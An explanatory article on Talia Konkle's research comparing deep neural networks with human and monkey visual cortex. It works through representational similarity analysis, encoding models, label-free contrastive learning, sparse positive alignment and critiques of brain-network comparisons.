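# Talia Konkle on what comparing brains and neural networks can show

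## How brains and networks are compared, and why Konkle does it

Talia Konkle is a vision scientist and professor of psychology at Harvard University. She is also a member of its Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Her early work used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to map the parts of the human brain that respond to pictures of objects. In the 2010s, when artificial neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs, she began to run the same experiments on them.

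Konkle maps tissue in the ventral visual stream, a chain of visual areas that starts at the back of the brain, runs along its underside and supports the recognition of objects, faces and scenes. Some patches of it are category-selective, meaning that on average they respond much more to one kind of picture, such as faces, than to others. But Konkle told McDonough (2024), in *What Computer Vision Models Reveal About Human Brains*, an interview for Harvard Medicine magazine, that there cannot be a neuron for every possible thing a person might see. Konkle and Alfonso Caramazza proposed that the cortex arranges everything else by whether a thing is alive and how big it is in the world. On their map, some zones respond most to large objects, some to small objects, and some to animals of any size.

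Konkle and others are still revising that map. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, tested it on three people who had each seen thousands of photographs covering 720 kinds of object. They again found the division between animate and inanimate things. The size map was more fragmented than the original, and large animals activated the face and body regions more than small animals did, which the three-zone scheme had not predicted. The team also tested 13 other properties, such as heaviness and naturalness. These all gave smooth maps too, and none clearly dominated.

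Konkle told McDonough that the early fMRI studies had produced clear theoretical ideas but that the field lacked computational models rich enough to test them. Deep networks provided such models. A deep network is a layered artificial neural network trained on data, here mostly images. Each unit, or artificial neuron, adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a single number. For instance, in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) ran the 240 pictures of animals and objects from an earlier brain-mapping study through AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, and looked for the same large-scale divisions.

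On her lab page, Konkle calls deep networks "model organisms". Biologists study fruit flies because they can breed, alter and look inside them, even though flies are very different from humans. Her lab similarly varies networks' architecture, the images they learn from and the goal of their training, then checks how well the resulting networks capture human brain activity and behaviour.

"You can make a solid case that the models are nothing like brains," Konkle told McDonough, and she said the two differ in complexity by many orders of magnitude. The similarity she has in mind is at a coarser scale, in how both process information from stage to stage. Some of this similarity is by design. Engineers borrowed the layered layout from the visual system, so the layout alone is weak evidence that networks work like brains. Researchers became interested because the networks' responses to images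 could predict brain responses, although nobody had built them to do so.

Her other reason is that networks are easier to experiment on than brains. Recording from a living brain is slow, and much of its wiring is inaccessible. In a network, researchers can measure the response of every unit to any image, or switch chosen units off (a "lesion") and see what stops working. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), which Konkle co-wrote, answers the complaint that networks are black boxes by calling them "transparent boxes". The phrase fairly describes how much access researchers have to networks, but not how well they understand them. The paper concedes that no known formula gives the outcome of training in advance, so researchers have to train the network to find out.

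Doerig and colleagues, including Konkle, treat a network as a theory of the brain stated precisely enough to test. Its architecture stands for built-in structure, its training images for experience, its objective for what a brain region might be optimised to do, and its learning rule for how connections change. Tiny changes to an image can fool a network without fooling a person, and some critics conclude that such networks are refuted as models of vision. Konkle and her co-authors take this failure as a sign that the network lacks some mechanism, which the next model should include. They answer the worry that no result could ever count against this approach by drawing on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Individual models can fail outright, they argue, and the programme as a whole is worth pursuing only while it keeps producing new predictions that experiments confirm.

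### The brain data

An fMRI scanner measures the pooled activity of small volumes of tissue, called voxels, rather than the activity of single neurons. Each voxel gives one number. Many recent comparisons between networks and brains use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection of fMRI recordings that Allen, St-Yves and colleagues describe in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 sessions spread across a year. Together they saw 70,566 different images. Most pictures appeared three times, and for each one the viewers had to say whether they had seen it before. The scanner's field strength was 7 tesla, well above that of an ordinary hospital machine, and the voxels measured 1.8 millimetres.

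The size of the dataset matters because a deep network has so many adjustable parts. Allen and colleagues trained one network from scratch to predict the brain responses. It did poorly with a few thousand trials, but with far more it matched a model built on AlexNet, which had learned from labelled photographs. After adjusting for noise, they estimate that the NSD holds about 22 times as much usable data as BOLD5000, the next largest collection of its kind. But the NSD covers only eight volunteers, picked from 14 for the quality of their scans, so it can show little about how people differ.

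Even good scans are noisy. If someone views the same photograph three times, a voxel's response will differ each time, and a model given only the photograph can't predict those differences. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that noise. In the NSD's visual cortex, it averages 36% of the variance in a voxel's responses, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 between prediction and measurement. Raw scores therefore understate how well a model does. If a model's predictions correlate with a typical voxel's responses at 0.30, it explains 0.30 squared, or 9%, of the variance, which is a quarter of the 36% that a perfect model would explain.

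### Comparing distances between images

Researchers can't directly match a network's responses to a brain's responses to the same pictures, because nobody knows which unit should correspond to which voxel, or whether any unit does. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method, RSA, compares two systems by which pairs of images produce similar or different responses in each.

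Suppose a network has only two units, and we show it three photographs: face A, face B and a house. Unit 1 responds with 8, 8 and 2, and unit 2 with 0, 2 and 1. Each photograph is then a point on a plane, with unit 1's response on the horizontal axis and unit 2's on the vertical.

Researchers then measure the distance between every pair of points. The two faces differ by 0 on unit 1 and by 2 on unit 2, so they lie 2 apart. Each face differs from the house by 6 on unit 1 and by 1 on unit 2, so it lies √(36 + 1), or about 6.1, from the house. These three distances are the network's representational geometry for this set of images. Researchers usually write them in a grid called a representational dissimilarity matrix.

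Finally, the researcher does the same with the brain. A region with 500 voxels also yields three distances for three photographs, so she can correlate the two lists directly. A real study would need far more than three pairs; 1,000 images give 499,500. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that comparing distances removes the need to match units with voxels. The method also works across species and instruments. An early study used it to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with fMRI scans of people who had looked at the same pictures.

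Turning the two axes by 45 degrees while keeping the three points in place shows what RSA leaves out. Each new unit is then a mix of the two old ones. New unit 1 is their difference (old unit 1 minus old unit 2) divided by √2, and new unit 2 is their sum divided by √2.

| Photograph | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 8 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
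| Face B | 8 | 2 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| House | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The points have not moved, so the distances are still 2, 6.1 and 6.1, and RSA would give a perfect match between the two versions. But a unit's tuning direction is the pattern of images that drive it strongly or weakly, and this has changed for both units. Before the turn, unit 1 was face-selective but responded the same to both faces, while unit 2 responded no more to faces, on average, than to the house. After the turn, both units are face-selective, responding far more to faces than to the house, and both respond differently to face A and face B.

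Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, state the general rule: the tuning of the units fixes the geometry, but the geometry does not fix the tuning. From the distances alone, one cannot say whether a few specialised neurons carry a distinction or whether it is spread over many. For some purposes that loss is harmless. If noise is equally strong in every direction, the distances are enough to work out how well the rest of the brain could tell any two images apart. (The invariance is exact for the straight-line distances used here. Many studies instead use one minus the correlation between two response patterns, and a rotation can alter that measure.)

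### Predicting one voxel at a time

The other common method starts from the single voxel. An encoding model is a regression that predicts a voxel's response to an image from a weighted sum of the network's units:

predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the responses of the *n* units to the image, the *w*'s are weights, and *b* is a constant. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits only the weights and the constant, separately for each voxel. Thomas Naselaris and colleagues, in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011), contrast this with decoding, which uses brain activity to work out what the person saw.

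The late layer of AlexNet that Doshi and Konkle used has 4,096 units, so a regression on it must fit 4,096 weights for every voxel from at most about 10,000 NSD images. With that many weights, a regression can fit the noise. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the model only on images that weren't used to fit it.

Gifford, Lahner and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into a public contest in *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge*. They released NSD responses to between 8,779 and 9,841 images per person and withheld the responses to another 159 to 395, which entrants had to predict. The organisers correlated predicted and measured responses at each point on the cortex, squared the result and divided it by the noise ceiling. Their baseline, a plain regression on AlexNet, captured about 40% of the predictable variance. Gifford and colleagues warn that predicting a phenomenon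 perfectly would not by itself explain it.

The rotation in the toy example doesn't affect how well an encoding model predicts either. If a voxel responded exactly like the old unit 1, a weight of 0.71 on each of the two new units would predict its response perfectly.

### Measuring alignment and increasing it

RSA and encoding models are both used in the larger study of representational alignment, the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. "Alignment" has a different sense in AI safety, where value alignment means building systems that accord with human values. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which Konkle co-wrote, distinguishes the two and leaves open whether progress on representational alignment would help with value alignment.

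The paper gives neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary for studies of alignment. Such a study shows data to two systems and measures how each responds. Usually it then converts the measurements into comparable representations. A function reduces the comparison to one score. In the toy example, the data would be the three photographs, the systems would be the network and the brain, the measurements would be the unit and voxel responses, the representations would be the two sets of distances, and the function would be the correlation between them.

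Studies with all these parts can still have different aims. Some researchers measure alignment, which is how similar the two systems are as they stand. Others try to increase it by changing one system to make it more like the other. "Bridging" falls between these aims and maps two systems into a shared space so that researchers can compare or pool them. Training a network on NSD responses, as Allen and colleagues did, is an attempt to increase alignment, whereas running Konkle's old picture sets through a ready-made AlexNet measures it.

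This distinction affects what a good score shows. If a network trained only on photographs predicts the ventral stream, the match shows what photographs and that kind of training can produce. If its makers trained it on brain responses, some match is expected, and the interesting question is how far it extends to new images. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the related point that a sufficiently powerful transformation can probably turn almost any high-dimensional representation into any other, so success on the fitted data shows very little. More alignment also doesn't always make a better system. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work by Sucholutsky and Griffiths in which models closely aligned with humans and models badly misaligned with them both learned well from a few examples, while those in between did worse.

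The choice of score also matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that carry the same two signals, A and B. The first devotes 99% of its neurons to A and 1% to B, and the second does the reverse. Regression would rate the systems identical because both signals can be read out of either one, but RSA would rate them very different because the signal that dominates the distances in one has little effect on the distances in the other. They don't say which measure is better, and they advise using several where possible.

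## What a match with the brain says about learning

Konkle's clearest inference from a match between a network and the brain is about how vision comes to sort the world into categories. Some theories hold that the visual system needs guidance to do this. For example, long-range connections to other parts of the brain might help it learn features that separate living from non-living things. A rival view is that things in the same category tend to look alike, so a general-purpose learner that picks up only visual differences will end up grouping them anyway.

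Early results with deep networks seemed to support the push, because the networks that resembled the ventral stream had learned from photographs with category labels. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, doubted this reading. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, including 90 breeds of dog, and these distinctions are far finer than those in most theories of the brain. Konkle and Alvarez therefore trained a network without labels.

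### Training without labels

Their method is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell each image apart from the others. At each step, the program makes five altered copies of a photograph by cropping, resizing and changing the colours. A slightly modified AlexNet turns each copy into a list of 128 numbers, which one can picture as a point on a sphere. Training then adjusts the network so that the five points move towards their average and away from the stored points of the 4,096 most recent images. The procedure uses no category labels, so if the network processes one photograph of a dog while another is among the stored images, training pushes their points apart.

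To see whether categories had emerged anyway, Konkle and Alvarez gave each test photograph the most common label among its 200 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. They used labels with the label-free networks only at this step, after training. These networks got 37.3% of photographs right on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A network of the same design trained with labels got 58.8%, and untrained networks got 3.5%.

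Konkle and Alvarez then turned to fMRI data from seven people who had viewed eight items, each at five orientations, and ten others who had viewed 72 everyday inanimate objects. For each voxel, they fitted an encoding model on all the images but one and used it to predict the response to the image left out. Once they had a prediction for every image, they used RSA to compare the predicted patterns with the measured ones.

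In 56 of 60 comparisons, the label-free network did better than the label-trained one or did not differ significantly from it. After correction for the number of tests, the label-trained network never did significantly better. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the networks are equal, especially with so few volunteers, but the comparisons show no sign of the advantage that labels gave in classification.

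### The argument and its limit

The argument from these results has four premises:

1. The network's training used no category labels.
2. The network nevertheless came to group photographs by category, far better than an untrained network does.
3. It matched brain responses about as well as a network with the same architecture and training photographs that did learn from labels.
4. If a system can acquire a representation without some ingredient, that ingredient is not necessary for acquiring it.

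It follows that category labels are not necessary for learning a representation that groups objects by category and fits the ventral stream this well.

The conclusion is about what a learner can get from images, and it leaves open how people learn. Children might still use words or innate biases to learn categories. Konkle and Alvarez call their models "computational existence proofs" and say they do not intend them as direct models of the brain.

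Konkle and Alvarez also suggest, more boldly, that telling every view apart from every other is a plausible goal for the ventral stream. One result they cite gives this some support. Zhuang and colleagues found that networks with contrastive training fit recordings from monkeys as well as networks trained on labels did, while networks trained on other label-free goals, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next video frame, fit worse. Training without labels is therefore not enough for a good fit.

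Premise 3 also depends somewhat on the method. When Konkle and Alvarez used plain RSA, which gives every unit equal weight, the label-trained network matched brain responses to rotated objects better in the anterior (front) part of object-responsive cortex. They suspect this is because none of their five copies was rotated.

### How the choice of pictures changes the verdict

How brain-like the networks seemed differed greatly between the two sets of pictures. The table shows how much of the predictable variance each kind of network captured.

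| Brain region | Rotated objects, label-free | Rotated objects, label-trained | 72 inanimate objects, label-free | 72 inanimate objects, label-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 88% | 82% | 74% | 65% |
| Posterior object cortex | 84% | 91% | 47% | 41% |
| Anterior object cortex | 94% | 87% | 32% | 28% |

The label-free network explains nearly all of the explainable variation in anterior object cortex for the rotated objects, but only about a third for the 72 inanimate objects. Testing only the rotated set would therefore have made the network seem a much more complete account of this region than it is. The rotated set has only eight items and includes both living and non-living things, so some of the differences between them are large, while the inanimate set requires finer distinctions.

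The existence proof therefore shows only that labels are unnecessary for the part of the brain's representation that the label-free network captures. Labels did not help with the rest either, since the label-trained network captured even less of the representation.

Konkle and Alvarez think the networks may lack good enough information about shape. Earlier work on the same brain data found that responses in anterior cortex matched people's judgements of how similar objects are in shape better than their judgements of how similar they are in meaning. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet, which scan an image with small repeated filters, tend to rely on local texture. The explanation fits both facts, but the paper did not test it by giving a network better information about shape.

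The training images mattered little. Konkle and Alvarez trained more label-free networks on a different collection of objects, on scenes, on faces, and on mixtures of all three. These networks' correlations with the brain data differed from an ImageNet-trained network's by less than 0.044 on average. The network trained only on faces matched the brain data for the rotated objects clearly less well than the ImageNet network, but it did as well for the 72 inanimate objects in anterior cortex. Another team trained a network on video from cameras worn by babies, and it did not close the gap there either.

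In 2021, a larger survey by Conwell, Prince and colleagues, including Konkle, compared 72 networks with fMRI data from 16 visual regions. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* also found that even stark differences in architecture, such as having no convolution at all, made very little difference to the fit. The training task had clear effects, and networks trained to categorise or trained without labels consistently did relatively well.

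### Why different networks score alike

If networks with such different designs and goals fit the brain about equally well, something they share may account for most of that fit. Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for shared features in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a network's responses vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. This gave them more than 200,000 dimensions from trained networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or task.

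For each dimension, the researchers measured how well other networks could predict it and how well the brain activity of the eight NSD volunteers could. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little counterpart in the brain. A small fraction appeared in nearly every network, and brain activity predicted these best. The rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.61 and 0.68. Part of this correlation arises because responses tend to vary most along shared dimensions. With the amount of variation held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

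Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its 10 or even 5 most widely shared dimensions. The RSA scores against visual cortex barely fell, and on average they rose slightly in the trained networks. So a high RSA score may reflect only a few dimensions that almost any trained vision network would have.

Several of the networks that differed in task were trained without labels, yet they converged on much the same dimensions as the one that learned to classify objects. This supports the claim that labels are unnecessary, but it weakens the bolder suggestion about the brain's goal. Some of those networks had learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, or to tell how far an image had been turned. If these tasks also lead to the shared dimensions, we can't infer from a good RSA score which task the brain is solving.

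Learning still matters on this account. Untrained networks also share dimensions, but these match the brain much less well and mostly reflect simple properties such as broad gradients of brightness. Chen and Bonner also don't claim that all trained networks are equally good models, and the networks' RSA scores did vary. They add that what counts as universal depends on which networks one compares. If researchers trained every network to count red pixels, all of them would share a dimension that was useless for vision.

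### The objection from confounds

Some critics doubt that a good score shows much. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point out that a digital clock can predict a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in entirely different ways. They argue that in most comparisons with the brain, the pictures differ in shape, colour, texture and other features at once, and a single score averages over all these differences, so it doesn't show which features produced the match.

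They support this with simulations by Dujmović and colleagues, who added a small patch of pixels to each photograph in a position that indicated its category. A network trained on these photographs learned to classify them by the patch. When the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in recordings from monkey visual cortex, the network's RSA score against those recordings was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers had to arrange this match, so the result shows that a false match is possible but not how common such matches are.

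Konkle and Alvarez's design answers part of the objection. They kept the architecture and photographs the same and changed only the training goal, so they can tell what difference the labels made. Bowers and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that even a controlled comparison between two models doesn't reveal which visual properties account for the scores.

The two sides nearly agree about texture. Konkle and Alvarez believe the networks succeed because texture-like features are widespread in the ventral stream too. Bowers and colleagues suggest that texture features in the network may instead predict shape features in the brain, since shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs. To decide between these explanations, researchers need pictures that separate shape from texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Neither of the picture sets Konkle and Alvarez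 used was built to do this.

Doerig, Konkle and their colleagues argue, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that a research programme can survive the failure of individual models, so such failures need not count against deep networks as models of vision in general. They call the known failures "signposts, not roadblocks", and labels are one of their examples. Critics had objected that people don't need millions of labelled examples to learn to see. Researchers then trained networks without labels and found that they matched the brain at least as well as networks trained with labels.

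Konkle co-wrote *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a direct reply to Bowers that describes networks as a language for stating hypotheses. Since a network can in principle implement any computation, no experiment could refute all networks at once. The paper also calls the choice between large benchmarks and controlled experiments a "false dichotomy". Researchers can test more precise questions with controlled experiments, but may miss what makes seeing hard in realistic conditions. Benchmarks of natural images cover more ground, but Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the results risk being inconclusive because the benchmarks aren't designed to distinguish one mechanism from another.

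In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and his co-authors answer that they never proposed abandoning networks. They object to prediction without explanation, and they say that Golan and colleagues did not address this objection. On that narrower point they seem to be right. A research programme can be productive even if some of its high scores come from confounds, and the defence of the programme doesn't identify which ones. Doerig and colleagues describe a stronger test, in which researchers use a network to design images that drive chosen neurons harder than natural images do. This is an intervention and not just a correlation, but it hasn't settled the question about labels.

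A confound in the brain comparison would do limited damage to the existence proof. The grouping by category in premise 2 doesn't depend on brain data, so the confound can't affect it. Premise 3 is more vulnerable, because two networks could match the brain equally well because of the same confound.

### Language models and monkeys

Language models make it harder to read a match with the brain as evidence about learning. Several studies have found that a model trained only on text can predict activity in human visual cortex from written captions of the pictures people were viewing. Some researchers took this to suggest that language shapes human vision. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, including Konkle, tested that idea on monkeys, which have no language, in *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025). They reasoned that if the success of language models is evidence that language has shaped vision, the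 models should not predict activity in monkeys' visual cortex as well. They call this test the "monkey razor".

The researchers used fMRI data from four people and electrode recordings from six macaques, who had all seen the same 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). They gave the photographs to vision models and five captions per photograph to language models, averaging the results across the captions. They then fitted encoding models in the usual way.

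| Brain region | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

In high-level cortex, the language models scored about the same in humans and macaques. They did much worse in early visual cortex, which suggests that they could not fit just any data. The models that did best on humans also tended to do best on macaques, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

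The gap between vision and language models was wider in macaques, however, which could mean that language adds something in humans. Conwell and colleagues tested this by predicting human responses from macaque activity, the best vision model and the best language model together. Of the variance that these three explained, 67% was common to the macaques and at least one of the models. The vision model alone accounted for 18.4% and the language model alone for 14.6%. The language model's share should have been larger than the vision model's if language were what set human visual cortex apart. They conclude that text reflects the statistics of the visible world, and that language models learn these statistics from text. They add that language may matter more in certain anterior and lateral regions, where the language model explained more of the specifically human variance.

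A text-only language model predicts human high-level visual cortex almost as well as vision models do, even though it has never processed an image. This doesn't show that images are unnecessary for learning a visual representation, as premise 4 would seem to imply. The model's test inputs were captions that people wrote after looking at the photographs, so human vision had already done the recognising. An existence proof works only if the supposedly unnecessary ingredient is absent from the whole procedure, including the test inputs.

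Konkle and Alvarez's network meets this requirement better, because its input was the photographs themselves. The choice of training pictures could still have introduced category information, since ImageNet is organised around object categories and tends to show objects close up and centred. But the network they trained on scenes fitted the brain about as well, so the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain much of the match.

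### Do better AI models fit the brain better?

Better object classifiers do not always fit the brain better, which is evidence against the idea that learning to classify is what makes networks brain-like. Doerig and colleagues note that in 2014 the models that did best on engineering benchmarks also predicted brain activity best, but that this is no longer true. Among the networks Konkle and Alvarez tested on the 72 inanimate objects, classification accuracy ranged from 26% to 73%, and the more accurate ones were no more brain-like. Newer contrastive networks that rivalled label-trained ones in accuracy did not close the gap in anterior cortex.

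Such comparisons mix many differences between models. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained over 600 networks themselves, varying their size and the amount of training data. They compared them with recordings from monkeys and with behaviour in object-recognition tests, and fitted these curves, on which 1 would be a perfect score:

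brain score = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10¹³. When *C* rises from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the brain score goes from about 0.35 to 0.42 and the behaviour score from 0.19 to 0.39. Another hundredfold increase adds only 0.03 to the brain score but 0.15 to the behaviour score. On these curves, the brain score would never exceed 0.48 however much computing was used, while the behaviour score would keep rising towards 1. A network can therefore become more like a primate in which objects it confuses without its internal activity becoming much more like a primate's brain activity.

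Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that as networks became more accurate at classifying images, their fit to the brain first improved and then declined. In a public benchmark of recordings from monkeys' high-level visual cortex, the fit peaked at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. The same pattern appeared when they tested hundreds of ready-made networks on a second set of recordings. Of these networks, 111 classified images as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the monkey data no better than a network from 2019.

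Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use cues that people don't. They asked volunteers to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Past a certain accuracy, the overlap dropped sharply, as networks came to rely on things like background texture. When the team trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the fit with monkey visual cortex improved significantly. This suggests that the decline comes from how engineers now train networks, and that different training could reverse it.

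## Why a good fit need not mean shared features

Rotating a network's responses leaves its RSA and encoding scores unchanged, so both methods can give a high score whatever the tuning directions of the single units. Konkle and three co-authors think this is a serious weakness. In *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems* (Prince, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), they argue that an encoding model can alter a network's features so much that nobody can tell whether a good prediction comes from the network or from the fitting. They care about tuning because people with damage to a face-selective area tend to have trouble with faces in particular, so the selectivity of a patch of cortex is a good guide to what it does.

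### A perfect fit from the wrong unit

Suppose we show three photographs, of a face, a street and a beach, and record the responses of one voxel and two network units. We then subtract each one's average from its responses, so a positive number means an above-average response.

| Photograph | Face voxel | Face unit | Scene unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Street | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Beach | −1 | −1 | 1 |

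The scene unit responds least to the photograph that drives the voxel most, but an encoding model can use negative weights. A weight of −1 turns the scene unit's responses into 2, −1 and −1, which predict the voxel's responses perfectly. The prediction would also work on new photographs, as long as those with faces showed little of a scene.

If we ban negative weights, this no longer works. Any positive weight on the scene unit makes the prediction worse, so the best fit sets the weight to 0 and predicts the voxel's average every time. The face unit still gives a perfect fit with a weight of 1.

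The ban is not enough by itself. A network could also have one unit that responds with 1, −2 and 1 and another that responds with 1, 1 and −2. Neither singles out the face, since the first responds just as much to the beach and the second just as much to the street. Yet their sum is 2, −1 and −1, another perfect fit. Prince and colleagues therefore also want the weights to be sparse, meaning that few units get any weight. They favour the lasso, a kind of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' sizes and sets many of them to exactly zero. The face unit matches the voxel with a total weight of 1 and the mixed pair needs 2, so the lasso would pick the face unit.

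The paper also proposes a measure of how far a fit has to turn the units, called tuning reorientation:

Θ = Σ|*w*ᵢ|(1 − cosᵢ) / Σ|*w*ᵢ|

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight on unit *i*, and cosᵢ compares that unit's responses to the images with the target's. It is 1 when the two response patterns are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite, so Θ is a weighted average that ranges from 0 to 2.

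We multiply the scene unit's responses by the voxel's and add the products, which gives −4 − 1 − 1 = −6. We then divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, √6 × √6 = 6, to get a cosine of −1. With a weight of −1, Θ = 1 × (1 + 1) / 1 = 2, the maximum. The face unit has a cosine of 1, so its Θ is 0. The two mixed units each have a cosine of 0.5, so each has a Θ of 0.5.

Θ does not measure how well a model predicts, so it can only supplement the usual score. Because Θ counts a flipped unit as a distortion by definition, a high value can't show that flipping is wrong.

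### The face-area test

Prince and colleagues tried this on the fusiform face area (FFA), a face-selective patch on the underside of the brain. They took an AlexNet trained without labels by a method called Barlow Twins and showed it the kind of pictures researchers use to locate face and scene areas in people. They picked the 100 most face-selective units and the 100 most scene-selective units from one late layer. They then used each set to predict the responses of FFA voxels in four NSD volunteers, fitting the weights on 1,000 photographs and testing on 515 others.

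With ordinary regression, the scene units predicted the face area as well as the face units did. This was true for all four kinds of regression the team tried, including the lasso, so sparsity alone didn't separate the two sets of units. Θ, however, was much higher for the scene units than for the face units. When the team required positive weights, the face units predicted about as well as before, but the scene units' scores fell sharply.

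The team then repeated the ordinary fits with 106 networks and added the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which prefers scenes. Face units and scene units again predicted both areas about equally well. If anything, the face units did better, even for the PPA. In each area, the mismatched units needed more reorientation.

The differences in Θ arise partly because the team chose units with very different tuning. The more important finding is that the predictions were equal. This is probably due in part to the photographs. A picture with a large face in it usually has little room for a street or a beach, so a weak response from a scene unit is a good sign of a face. The test shows that ordinary regression can produce a good fit from oppositely tuned units. But most studies fit a whole layer rather than a hundred hand-picked units, so it remains unclear how often published fits depend on oppositely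 tuned ones.

### Eleven areas from one network

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used the stricter method to support the claim in their title, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. In a Barlow Twins AlexNet, they found separate units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, although its training had not singled out these categories. They then modelled 11 category-selective areas in the eight NSD volunteers, using only face units for face areas, only scene units for scene areas, and so on. They required all weights to be sparse and positive.

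The table gives their results for four of the areas. The first score is the correlation between an area's predicted and measured average responses across 515 test photographs. The second is the correlation between predicted and measured distances for all 132,355 pairs of those photographs.

| Brain area | Preferred category | Average response | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area (FFA-1) | Faces | 0.58 | 0.47 |
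| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Extrastriate body area | Bodies | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Visual word form area (VWFA-1) | Written words | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Units whose preference matched a brain area's nearly always predicted that area best. With ordinary regression, that advantage largely disappeared, and all four kinds of unit predicted reasonably well.

Konkle and her co-authors also tested an AlexNet trained only to tell 3,372 people apart by their faces. It identified about 84% of photographs correctly when tested on new people, but it matched the FFA less well than the general network's face units did. It scored 0.32 on the FFA's average response, against 0.58 for the face units, even though its fit could draw on every unit in a layer. For distances it scored 0.16 against 0.47. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle conclude that face areas are part of a general system for telling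 all images apart, and that such areas can arise without any mechanism specific to faces.

They concede that the 515 photographs limit this conclusion. NSD pictures show everyday scenes, and the team did not test whether the general network also better explains how a face area's response differs from one face to another. Much of the variation in the area's response to such pictures may depend on whether a face is present at all, and a network trained only on faces is poorly suited to scenes without them. Other evidence is mixed. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only to categorise objects fail to tell individual faces apart, which the FFA presumably helps to do. But when Grossman and colleagues recorded from face-selective sites in 33 patients, a network trained on ImageNet matched the responses better than a face-trained one did, even for sets of pictures containing only faces.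 Konkle and her co-authors treat the question as open and call for tests with many individual faces, bodies and words.

### When the pictures produce the match

Two quite different features can produce the same tuning on a particular set of pictures, so requiring similar tuning does not rule out every false match. If every face in a test set had a red dot in the corner, a unit that responded only to red dots would match the face voxel with a weight of 1 and a Θ of 0.

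Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in RSA in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their simulation with monkey recordings, they used the brain data to decide where to put the telltale patches. In another simulation, they placed the telltale feature without using brain data. They took pictures from six categories, which earlier studies had shown to people and monkeys, and added to each picture a pixel whose position gave away the category. The pixels for animate things were near one another and far from those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies.

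A network that learned to classify the pictures by this pixel matched the geometry of human high-level visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. When the researchers placed the pixels at random, the match was significantly worse. Real features may well follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only one of these features could still get the distances roughly right. Dujmović and colleagues admit that they don't know whether such confounds explain the scores in existing studies. They object to the conclusions about mechanism that people draw from RSA, but they see good uses for the method.

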